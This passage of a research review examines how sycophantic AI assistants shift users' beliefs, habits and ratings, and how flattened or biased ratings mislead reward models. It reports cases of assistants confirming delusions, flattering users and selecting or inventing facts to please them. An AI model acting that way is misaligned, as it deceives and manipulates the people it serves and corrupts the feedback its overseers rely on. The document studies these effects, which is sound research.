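Another objection is that some of the conversations classed as risky may have been good ones. A moderate risk to a user's actions means that the user regularly hands over some significant decisions, for example by repeatedly asking what to do. In the December sample, moderate cases were about fifty times as common as severe ones. If the rated sample had a similar mix, most of the high ratings for this group went to conversations in which Claude gave clear directions to people who wanted them, and some of those ratings were probably deserved.

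The same difficulty affects the study's second test. Sharma and colleagues examined whether one of Anthropic's reward models, known as a preference model, favoured risky conversations, as users appeared to. The model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers wrote 3,600 artificial conversations with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a bad answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and another model judged whether each answer supported the distortion or resisted it. The researchers then used best-of-*N* sampling, which takes *N* of the answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. The share of harmful answers among those selected would rise with *N* if the preference model favoured them and fall if it penalised them.

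The share changed little in either direction. For comparison, the researchers also tried one artificial selector that avoided harmful answers where possible and another that always chose them. The results suggest that the preference model did not have the strong bias one might expect from the raw ratings, but it did not protect users either. A level average can also hide opposite preferences in different conversations, and choosing the best of 32 answers optimises much less strongly than reinforcement learning.

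Sharma and colleagues published four pairs of answers in which the preference model gave the higher score to the one classed as harmful. In one pair, a user who is struggling with a report and has not eaten by one in the afternoon asks Claude to decide what she should do. Both answers advise her to eat and then return to the report. The higher-scoring answer (0.838) gives her direct instructions. The other (−0.139) begins by declining to "just" tell her what to do and ends by asking what sounds more doable.

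In this case the preference model's choice is easy to defend. The user asked for a decision because she couldn't think straight, and the advice was harmless. That defence is much weaker in the severe cases, in which Claude confirmed that a user was a prophet or the target of a conspiracy. The researchers acknowledge that their grader was noisy and sometimes scored two answers with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best". They also acknowledge that the high user ratings could reflect a lasting desire to defer to others. The test is therefore better evidence that the preference model's scores don't depend on how an answer treats the user's autonomy than that they don't depend on harm.

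### Looking for changes in the people who rate

None of the three cases was designed to detect lasting changes in users. OpenAI withdrew its update after four days, Meta's tests lasted a week, and the Claude study examined individual conversations without following users over time. Two other sets of results cover longer periods.

Meta's reward models quickly became less accurate at predicting annotators' choices. A model trained on choices up to 23 September 2024 matched the annotators' choices on 72.5% of the pairs in its most recent batch of recorded conversations, but on only 57.2% of those in October's batch. For pairs that annotators judged while chatting with the bot themselves, the match rate fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing. The annotators' standards may have changed after months of talking to Meta's chatbots.

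Results from the later reward models make it less likely that the annotators' preferences changed. The December model was trained on all four batches, and on recorded conversations it matched the annotators' choices for 73.5% to 75.4% of the pairs in each. If annotators had begun to prefer the kind of answer they used to reject, a single model would have had trouble matching both their old and new choices, unless the conversations contained clues to when they took place. More likely, the annotators were judging new kinds of answers because the chatbot and its uses had changed. The result also concerns paid annotators working to nearly constant guidelines, so it reveals little about the standards of ordinary users.

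In the Claude ratings, the share of conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. It rose even within the subjects where such risks are most common, so changes in topic cannot explain the whole increase. Signs that users were in a vulnerable state also became more frequent. These trends are consistent with people growing more dependent on the chatbot or more willing to let it decide for them.

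The rising share of risky conversations could also reflect a change in who submits ratings. Sharma and colleagues point out that, as Claude makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people have reason to complain about them. Suppose that 1,000 ratings include 50 from risky conversations and 400 complaints about mistakes. If the complaints fall by half and nothing else changes, the risky conversations make up 50 of 800 ratings, so their share rises from 5% to 6.25%. Other possible causes are the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, shortly before the sharpest rise, and a growing willingness among users to discuss personal problems. Researchers cannot separate these explanations with the existing data. They would need to follow the same people over time, ideally after assigning them at random to different assistants.

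## How agreeable assistants change the people who rate them

Researchers have begun to randomly assign people to more and less agreeable assistants and record how those people change. A month with a flattering assistant could make the user who quarrelled with her brother surer that he was in the wrong. She might take her next quarrel to the assistant instead of to a friend, or give a frank answer a lower score than she would have a month earlier.

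Changes in a user's beliefs, habits and scoring are all changes in the user state θ, but only a change in how she scores the same answer corrupts her ratings directly. A new belief affects only her ratings of answers that touch on it. A new habit doesn't change her ratings, but it increases her return visits, which a company may also take as approval. Most experiments so far have measured beliefs and habits.

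### Surer of being right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026) compared the advice of 11 language models with that of people. On everyday advice questions, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models did so much more often. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by users the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the user in 51% of these posts. When the models took a clear position on harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed 47% of them. Overall, the paper reports that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. This seems to be an average gap in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design.

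In three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, the researchers compared a model that endorsed the participant's behaviour with one that disapproved of it. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which the forum had ruled against the author, and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with the model over eight turns.

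| Effect of the sycophantic model, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

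The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, but they came from a single conversation. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had used the disapproving model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the agreeable one. Participants trusted the agreeable model more and often described it as "objective" or "fair".

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated the reply more highly than those who thought it came from an AI system, but it didn't influence their judgment any more. So an answer can change a user's mind even if she gives it a mediocre rating.

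The study had no neutral model, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving model persuading people to apologise. Participants gave their ratings after the conversation, so, as with Claude's users, a high rating could mean either that the conversation changed their minds or that they already liked agreement.

### Confidence without discovery

An assistant can also mislead people without praising them, through the examples it chooses. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, begin with a user who reasons perfectly. She has some initial data *d*₀ and assigns a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀) to each hypothesis *h* about how the world works. She draws one hypothesis, *h*\*, at random according to those probabilities and tells it to the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would reply with an example from the real world. The sycophantic one draws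 its example from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the distribution of data she would expect if *h*\* were true. She doesn't know this, so she treats the example as independent evidence.

Any one user keeps seeing examples that fit the hypothesis she stated, so she becomes more and more confident of it. But averaged over the hypotheses she might state and the examples she might get, her beliefs stay exactly the same, because the examples arrive in the proportions she already expects.

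Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, each participant proposed a rule, said how confident they were, and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Someone who proposed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits that rule, or 2-8-14, which doesn't.

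| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that contradicted the participant's rule | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the participant's rule | 8.4% |
| Behaved as it does by default | 5.9% |

The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. The clearest difference was between random examples and the default chatbot. The difference between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. The chatbot that praised people did no worse than the default one, which suggests the examples mattered more than the praise in this task.

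Other evidence conflicts on whether agreeable assistants make people more confident. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, found in three experiments with 3,285 people that agreeable chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty in them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, but the rise was statistically similar whether the assistant was objective, sycophantic or left at its default. Participants still rated the objective assistant lower on respect.

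### How a rational user can be led astray

News reports describe people who came to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether this happens only when the user reasons badly. In their model, a user and a bot discuss a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps.

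1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately collects two facts. In the simulations, each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π, it makes whichever report will most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent the fact. Otherwise it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
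4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The result depends on what the user assumes about the bot in step 4. A naive user knows how reliable the facts are but believes that the bot always picks one at random and reports it truthfully. Each report therefore multiplies her odds in favour of the claim it supports by 3/2. If she starts undecided, she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood after hearing 12 more reports for it than against it, which the paper calls a catastrophic spiral.

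Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π. With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened. They were significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half the users became certain of the falsehood. The other half became certain of the truth, although the bot had given them no information about it. A bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level of π.

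Preventing the bot from lying reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the bot always tries to please the user but can report only true facts. When she states the falsehood, the bot can support her unless both its facts point towards the truth, which gives it a 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, chance of success. When she states the truth, it can support her 84% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, she can expect to hear more true facts for it than against it.

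The paper also models an informed user, who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and estimates π as she goes. She spirals much less often, but when π is between 0.1 and 0.5 she still spirals significantly more often than she would with an impartial bot. Above that range, the bot agrees so consistently that she notices and stops trusting it. A bot that selects true facts is more dangerous to her than one that invents them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

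Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but that holds only if people get their information the way she does. She hears only from the bot, whereas a real user can also read a newspaper or ask her doctor. Real users can also notice flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants easily told highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. But in studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some users who noticed flattery became sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even desirable.

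The model explains how beliefs might change over a long conversation, but it doesn't include ratings. If users reward whatever confirms their beliefs, as the ratings of some Claude conversations suggest, a spiral would also produce good ratings.

### Where people take their problems

A single conversation can't show whether people come to rely on an agreeable assistant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, one lasting three weeks, with 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations in total. The researchers preregistered all five, publishing their plans before collecting the data. Their assistants were versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides. Cheng and colleagues had no such neutral comparison.

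The early studies found that people would rather get understanding and encouragement from those close to them than from an AI system. The sycophantic assistant gave more of both than the neutral one, but no more practical advice. After one conversation with it, participants expected it to take slightly more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through.

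For the three-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to the sycophantic assistant, the neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, chosen because uncritical support could do harm. The assistants kept no memory from one conversation to the next.

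Each week, participants said how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assistant and to close friends and family. By the end, those with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to turn to it as to friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (about 0.19 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect). This difference appeared early in the trial and persisted. Because participants were asked about their own assistant, their answers may partly reflect how much they liked it. They also may not act on the inclinations they reported.

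Participants with the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 points, against 5.70 in the neutral group), although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to the assistant making people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, so that human company seemed less special. If so, participants had changed how they judged the people in their lives. But the sycophantic assistant also gave more self-focused advice, so those who followed it may actually have had worse conversations with friends. This was an exploratory measure, and the effect needs replication.

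Several expected harms did not appear. Compared with the neutral assistant, the sycophantic one had no significant effect on intellectual humility, emotional well-being, or how well participants felt other people understood them. It also did not lead participants to rate themselves more favourably relative to the average person, an effect that Rathje and colleagues had found after brief conversations. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict.

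In the last study, 500 people tried all three assistants without being told which was which, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people were more likely to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ in how often they cited usefulness. None of these people had taken part in the three-week trial, so their choice shows what users like at first, not whether three weeks of agreement makes people want more of it.

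*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that in another trial, Fang and colleagues followed chatbot users for four weeks and found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on their habits. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they may have used it more because they were lonely.

### Liking less and wanting more

If agreeable assistants taught people to value agreement more, ratings of those assistants should rise with use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a different pattern in a four-week trial that began with 2,028 British adults. The trial studied relationship-seeking, which includes warmth, humour, claims of feelings and signs of investment in the user.

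The researchers controlled relationship-seeking with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B while it wrote. A multiplier λ set the strength, from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest. Participants could not easily talk the model out of its assigned style, although users often can when a written instruction sets the style. Relationship-seeking differs from sycophancy, but the model's average score on sycophancy tests rose with it, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5.

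Participants talked to their assigned model every weekday and rated how likeable, engaging and helpful it was on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, relationship-seeking models scored 11 points higher for engagement than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the relationship-seeking models and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones, each by slightly under 0.2 points per session. Helpfulness ratings were similar for both throughout.

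Wanting changed differently from liking. People with relationship-seeking models felt sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. The sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Across all groups, 23% of participants wanted the assistant more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, an estimated one more person showed this pattern. A month with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

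A company could therefore see an assistant's ratings fall while return visits rise. People found moderately warm models, at about λ = 0.5, the most appealing and became most attached to them, while the warmest models put them off.

In other trials that collected repeated ratings, the ratings moved in different directions. Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less well understood by their assistants as the weeks passed, while Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt better understood by sycophantic and neutral assistants. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), ratings of an exercise-coaching chatbot rose modestly over several weeks, whether or not it was empathetic. But 18 participants did not complete the six-week study, so the rise may partly reflect who stayed.

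### Rating the same answers

Kirk and colleagues come closest to measuring whether people's rating standards change. Each participant repeatedly rated a model whose style stayed fixed. Ratings of warm and cold models converged, and because assignment was random, a general loss of interest can't explain this. But participants never rated the same answer twice. Warm conversations may have become repetitive, and their ratings may have fallen for that reason rather than because participants' standards changed.

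To test directly whether agreeable assistants change how people rate answers, researchers could randomly assign people to several weeks with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one or none. Everyone would rate the same prewritten answers before and after, without knowing where the answers came from. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) used part of this design. People judged how plausible fixed answers were alongside arguments written by a language model, and the arguments swayed their judgments. However, people saw the arguments while rating, so the experiment measured immediate persuasion, not the lasting effect of earlier conversations.

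The set should include pairs of answers that give the same advice with and without flattery. In the earlier formula *s* = *b* + θ*f*, both answers in a pair have the same benefit *b*, so their ratings differ only because of the flattery *f* and how much the user cares about it, θ. If one answer has *f* = 2, the other has *f* = 0 and θ is 1, the flattering answer scores 2 points more. If that gap later grows to 6 points among people who used the sycophantic assistant but stays at 2 among the others, exposure has raised θ to 3. If exposed users have merely become more generous, both of their ratings will rise and the gap will stay the same, and if they have tired of flattery, the gap will shrink.

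Such a test would add little to the cost of a long trial. Researchers need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 per group, and Kirk and colleagues had about 400.

The main difficulty is choosing answers that participants care about, because users who rated advice on a stranger's quarrel would judge it as outside annotators do. Researchers could write answers for a few common conflicts and ask each participant to rate those for a conflict she has had. They should also repeat the ratings after a month without the assistant, because a difference immediately after the trial may only reflect a contrast with the last few conversations.

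## How ratings lose information about benefit

A user who rates an assistant's answers is in effect measuring their benefit, and a changed standard is only one way the measurement can go wrong. A bathroom scale has similar faults. Its zero can drift, and if its dial stops at 100 kilograms, everyone heavier gets the same reading. Someone who expects to weigh 70 kilograms may read a wavering needle as 70, and someone who dreads the result may stop using the scale.

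Ratings cluster at the top of the scale, and the standard users apply shifts. Users also adjust their ratings towards a number they have seen or expect, and dissatisfied users stop rating or leave. Each of these faults can contribute to flattening, in which good and bad interactions get nearly the same response.

### Higher approval, less information

Suppose that half of an assistant's answers are beneficial. At first, users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the beneficial answers and 40% of the others. Later, these rates rise to 95% and 90%. Half the answers are still beneficial, but mean approval has risen from 60% to 92.5%.

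Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It builds on entropy, the uncertainty about a question. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The entropy of a yes-or-no question is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely. An engineer who thinks a particular response is as likely to be beneficial as not therefore starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between benefit and the rating is the average amount by which seeing the rating reduces this uncertainty.

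1. Out of 100 answers in the first period, 40 beneficial ones and 20 others get a thumbs-up. An answer with a thumbs-up is therefore beneficial with probability 40/60, which leaves *H*(2/3) = 0.918 bits of uncertainty.
2. Of the 40 answers with a thumbs-down, 10 are beneficial, which leaves *H*(1/4) = 0.811 bits.
3. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.918 + 0.4 × 0.811 = 0.875 bits.
4. The mutual information is 1 − 0.875 = 0.125 bits.

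The same steps for the later period give 0.007 bits.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Mean approval | 60% | 92.5% |
| Chance that an answer with a thumbs-up is beneficial | 67% | 51% |
| Chance that an answer with a thumbs-down is beneficial | 25% | 33% |
| Mutual information per rating | 0.125 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Ratings needed of each kind of answer | about 20 | about 430 |

The last row gives the number of ratings that a researcher would need to tell the two kinds of answer apart, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates, the usual approximation is

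*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The gap in approval shrinks from 40 points to 5. Because the formula squares this gap, the number of ratings needed rises more than twentyfold. A thumbs-down still carries some information in the later period, but only 7.5% of answers get one.

Mutual information can also fall because the answers improve. If 95% of answers became beneficial and users kept rating as they did at first, approval would be 78% and each rating would carry only 0.026 bits, because there would be little uncertainty left about whether an answer was good. But about 20 ratings of each kind of answer would still be enough to tell good answers from bad ones. The clearest sign of flattening is therefore a narrowing gap between the approval rates of good and bad answers. An ordinary log of ratings doesn't show this gap, because it doesn't record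 which answers were good.

### Crowding at the top of the scale

Most ratings in online markets are now very high. Almost 95% of Airbnb hosts average between 4.5 and 5 stars, according to research cited in *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024).

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines how ratings rose on a site where employers hire people for remote work, such as programming, and rate them afterwards on a five-star scale. The average rating rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other markets for which the researchers obtained data.

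Ratings may have risen because the workers got better, so the researchers used employers' written comments as a second measure of satisfaction. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the words, then applied it to later reviews. Actual ratings rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86, but the model predicted only 4.25 from the later comments. The 0.61-star difference, or 68% of the rise, was inflation, meaning higher ratings from employers who were no more satisfied. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

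The share of the rise attributed to lower standards depends on the method. Training the model on reviews from a later period gives 57%. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the research, gave at least 35–45%. If comments have also become more effusive, all these figures are too low.

The site also asked employers for a private rating that the worker would never see. Of those who answered that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% publicly gave at least four stars. In March 2015, the site began publishing each worker's average private rating, updating it only after five new ratings so that nobody could tell who had given which. The private ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of the comments hardly changed. The gap between the two widened by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, a small effect (8% of a standard deviation).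 Workers could not identify and punish a harsh employer, so Filippas and colleagues infer that employers mainly wanted to avoid harming the worker. This kindness can push ratings up further, because once most workers have five stars, a worker given four can lose a job.

The ratings also became less informative. The share of variation in ratings not explained by differences between workers rose from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016. This calculation assumes that the spread of workers' abilities stayed the same. If the weakest workers had left, the unexplained share would have risen even if every employer had rated honestly.

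The motive that drove up these ratings probably matters much less for AI systems, because a chatbot has no livelihood that a thumbs-down could harm. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where people rate products. But optimisation could also push ratings together near the top, because training favours anything that raises approval and bad answers have more room to rise. In the example, the approval rate of beneficial answers can rise by at most 20 points and that of the others by 60. A more pleasing tone could therefore bring both rates closer to 100% and narrow the gap between them, even if users' standards never changed.

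### When the standard moves

Organisational researchers met the problem of moving standards in the 1970s, when they surveyed people before and after training programmes. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change in a score in 1976, and *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) explains the distinction.

- Alpha change is real change in the thing rated. The assistant's advice on quarrels has improved, so its rating rises from 2 to 3.
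- Beta change is a change in the respondent's scale. The advice is the same, but what used to earn a 2 now earns a 3.
- Gamma change is a change in what the respondent takes the question to mean. A user who once understood "good advice" as advice that helped her make peace may now understand it as advice that takes her side.

Health researchers call the last two kinds response shift. George Howard and colleagues introduced the term in 1979 to explain why people who took a course designed to reduce dogmatism rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, even though they described the course as beneficial in interviews. Howard proposed that their standard for dogmatism had changed.

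Sprangers and Schwartz gave the most widely used definition of response shift in 1999, and *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its three parts. In recalibration, the standard behind the score changes. A man who rates his back pain 5 out of 10 has an attack of renal colic, learns what severe pain is like, and afterwards rates the same back pain 3. In reprioritisation, some parts of a judgment become more or less important, as when someone disabled in a car crash comes to value friendships more than physical ability. In reconceptualisation, the thing being judged takes on a new meaning. The user in the earlier table who came to expect flattery is an example of reprioritisation, because flattery began to count for more in her ratings.

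These shifts are common but mostly modest. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, 87% of which detected some response shift. But one study may test for dozens of possible shifts, and only 16% of the 4,868 effects tested were detected as shifts. The median sizes were mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations for recalibration and rarely above 0.15 for the other two kinds. These medians may be too high, because detected shifts made up 48% of the effects whose size the reviewers could determine, compared with 16% of all effects tested.

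Recalibration of this size would still matter in studies of AI assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues measured a shift of only about 0.19 standard deviations in where people take their problems. A typical recalibration could hide a real effect that small, or produce a false one if it occurred in only one group.

Patients may recalibrate more than users do, because a serious illness is a much greater shock than a new chatbot, and they may also do it for different reasons. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies, found that patients recalibrated by comparing themselves with their own earlier health, with people in poorer health, or with what they had expected. Users of an assistant might compare it with last year's version or with a rival product. If assistants keep improving, users may become more demanding, and ratings will then understate the gain in benefit.

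An average may also hide the raters who change most. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) tested new rating questions in an online labour market and found no visible inflation in average ratings over 90 days. But among clients who had given at least ten ratings, scores crept up, perhaps by as much as a full point by a client's hundredth rating. Newcomers kept the overall average down. The clients' standards may not have changed, since experienced clients may have learned to hire better people. An AI assistant with many new users could similarly have a steady average rating while ratings from its most frequent users drift.

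Real adaptation also makes ratings hard to interpret. People living with a disability generally rate their quality of life higher than others imagine. They may have adapted, so that their lives really are better than outsiders think, or they may be using the scale differently, which is called recalibration. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes patients who reported no improvement after surgery although they were recovering, and concludes that such data cannot distinguish recalibration from adaptation. Retrospective baselines and anchoring vignettes, which check how people use the scale, can help separate the two, but they have problems of their own.

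A user's standard can shift while her ratings still distinguish better answers from worse ones. If she adds one point to everything, an answer that earned 4 now earns 5 and one that earned 3 now earns 4. Comparing these scores directly with last year's would be wrong, but she still rates the better answer higher. If she adds another point, both answers earn 5 because the scale stops there, and no later correction can recover the difference from the scores.

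### Ratings drawn towards a number

Many recommender systems show people a predicted rating for a film before asking what they thought of it. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked users to rate films they had already rated. When the screen showed no prediction, users mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When it showed a prediction deliberately set one point above or below the user's earlier rating, the new ratings tended to move in the same direction.

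Those users were remembering films they had seen some time before, so their memories may have been easy to influence. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested people who had just watched or read what they were rating. The full journal version is *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013).

In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a television comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Most also saw a fake prediction of their rating, either 1.5 or 4.5.

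| When viewers saw the prediction | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Average rating after seeing 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as still in early development | 2.83 | 3.08 |

Viewers who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. Among those who saw a prediction before the episode, viewers shown a high one rated it 0.70 points (0.71 standard deviations) higher than viewers shown a low one. The effect was about as strong when the prediction came after the episode, so it probably did not change how much people enjoyed watching. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the prediction influenced viewers as they decided what rating to give. Describing the system as unfinished reduced the difference to 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. Viewers' trust in the source of the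 prediction therefore mattered, and they were not just copying the last number they saw.

The second experiment used a working recommender and 197 people, each of whom watched a programme they had not seen before. The researchers raised some of the displayed predictions by 1.5 points and lowered others by the same amount, which produced a difference of about half a point in the ratings (0.53 standard deviations). Showing accurate predictions made no difference compared with showing none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had shifted by various amounts. Ratings moved by 0.35 points on average for each point of shift.

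This pull makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose the system predicts 4.5 for a joke that a user would have rated 3 if left alone. If the system's own mistakes pull ratings as strongly as the researchers' shifts did, she rates the joke about 3.5, and the measured error is 1 point instead of 1.5. Her rating then contains less information about the joke, and when the company retrains the system on it, the system learns partly from its own mistake.

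This effect may also extend to implicit signals. In related research on songs, each extra star in a displayed recommendation increased what people were willing to pay by 10–15%, according to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School. Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* reports that in later experiments, a graphic scale from "hate it" to "love it" biased people less than a number did.

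Chatbots don't normally display a predicted thumbs-up, so these experiments apply to them only by analogy. An assistant that ends by saying it has fully solved the problem may have a similar effect, especially on a user who trusts it and cannot check, but the experiments didn't test such claims. They also measured ratings within minutes, so they don't show that anchors change tastes or standards for long.

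### Users who stop answering

Honest, accurate ratings can still mislead if the people who would have rated differently stay silent. Filippas and colleagues studied a labour market where 82% of employers left a rating, an unusually high share. Even there, employers who also wrote a comment gave higher ratings than those who left only a rating. The paper also cites Nosko and Tadelis, who found that dissatisfied eBay buyers often leave no feedback.

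When some users don't rate answers, the results can be heavily skewed even if nobody's opinion changes. In the first period of the worked example, 80% of users liked beneficial answers and 40% liked the others. If 10% of satisfied users press a button but only 2% of dissatisfied ones do, 1,000 beneficial answers get 80 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, so 95% of their ratings are positive. 1,000 other answers get 40 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down, so 77% are positive. Mean approval among those who respond is 88%, although only 60% of all users are satisfied. Telling the two kinds of answer apart takes about 52 ratings of each instead of 20.

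A company can recover some of the lost information from how often users rate answers at all. In this example, users rate 8.4% of beneficial answers, compared with 5.2% of the others. If the company counted thumbs-up per answer shown, instead of per rating received, it would find that beneficial answers get twice as many. This works only if satisfaction is the main reason people leave ratings. In practice, they also rate more when they have time or when the app prompts them.

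In some other markets, buyers seem less likely to review middling purchases. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) examined Evolution and Agora, two illegal online markets, and found that most reviews were very good, some were very bad and few were in between. Anthropic expects a similar pattern in Claude's ratings. If so, the ratings may be fairly good for identifying disastrous answers but provide little information about mediocre ones, which may fail users much more often.

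Users who leave a system, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, no longer rate it. This loses more information if the most demanding users leave first. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* finds that restaurant reviewers whose average ratings are low are better guides to quality. An assistant that drove such people away would lose some of its most informative raters while its average rating rose.

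### What a reward model learns from flat ratings

Training depends on telling which of two answers was better, so flattening affects it more than the high average suggests. In samples of 50 rated answers of each kind from the worked example, the beneficial answers almost always score higher at first. In the later period, they fail to score higher in about 22% of samples, because chance often outweighs a gap of five points. A reward model fitted to small samples will then learn preferences that are only noise, such as one against a topic that happened to attract a few harsh raters.

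More data solves this problem. A large service can easily collect 430 ratings of each kind, and it could answer broad questions even with very flat ratings. Noise remains a problem when the company divides the data into small subsets, as it must to learn what helps people with one rare illness or one particular user.

More data does not remove a bias. Suppose that a warm closing line adds five points to approval whatever the benefit of the answer. When benefit was worth 40 points, the closing line had little effect on what the reward model learned. Once benefit is worth only five, an unhelpful answer with the line scores as well as a helpful one without it, and the line is much easier to produce. The biases that Meta's team found in its thumbs data would gain influence in the same way. This argument assumes that the closing line keeps its effect as ratings rise. A crowded scale reduces the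 effects of both style and benefit, so style gains influence only if its effect shrinks less.

Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, can hide this loss. At first, a model that predicted thumbs solely from whether each answer was actually beneficial would be right 70% of the time. Later, a model that predicted a thumbs-up for every answer would be right 92.5% of the time. An engineer who tracked only accuracy would see a large improvement, even though the later model no longer distinguished between answers.

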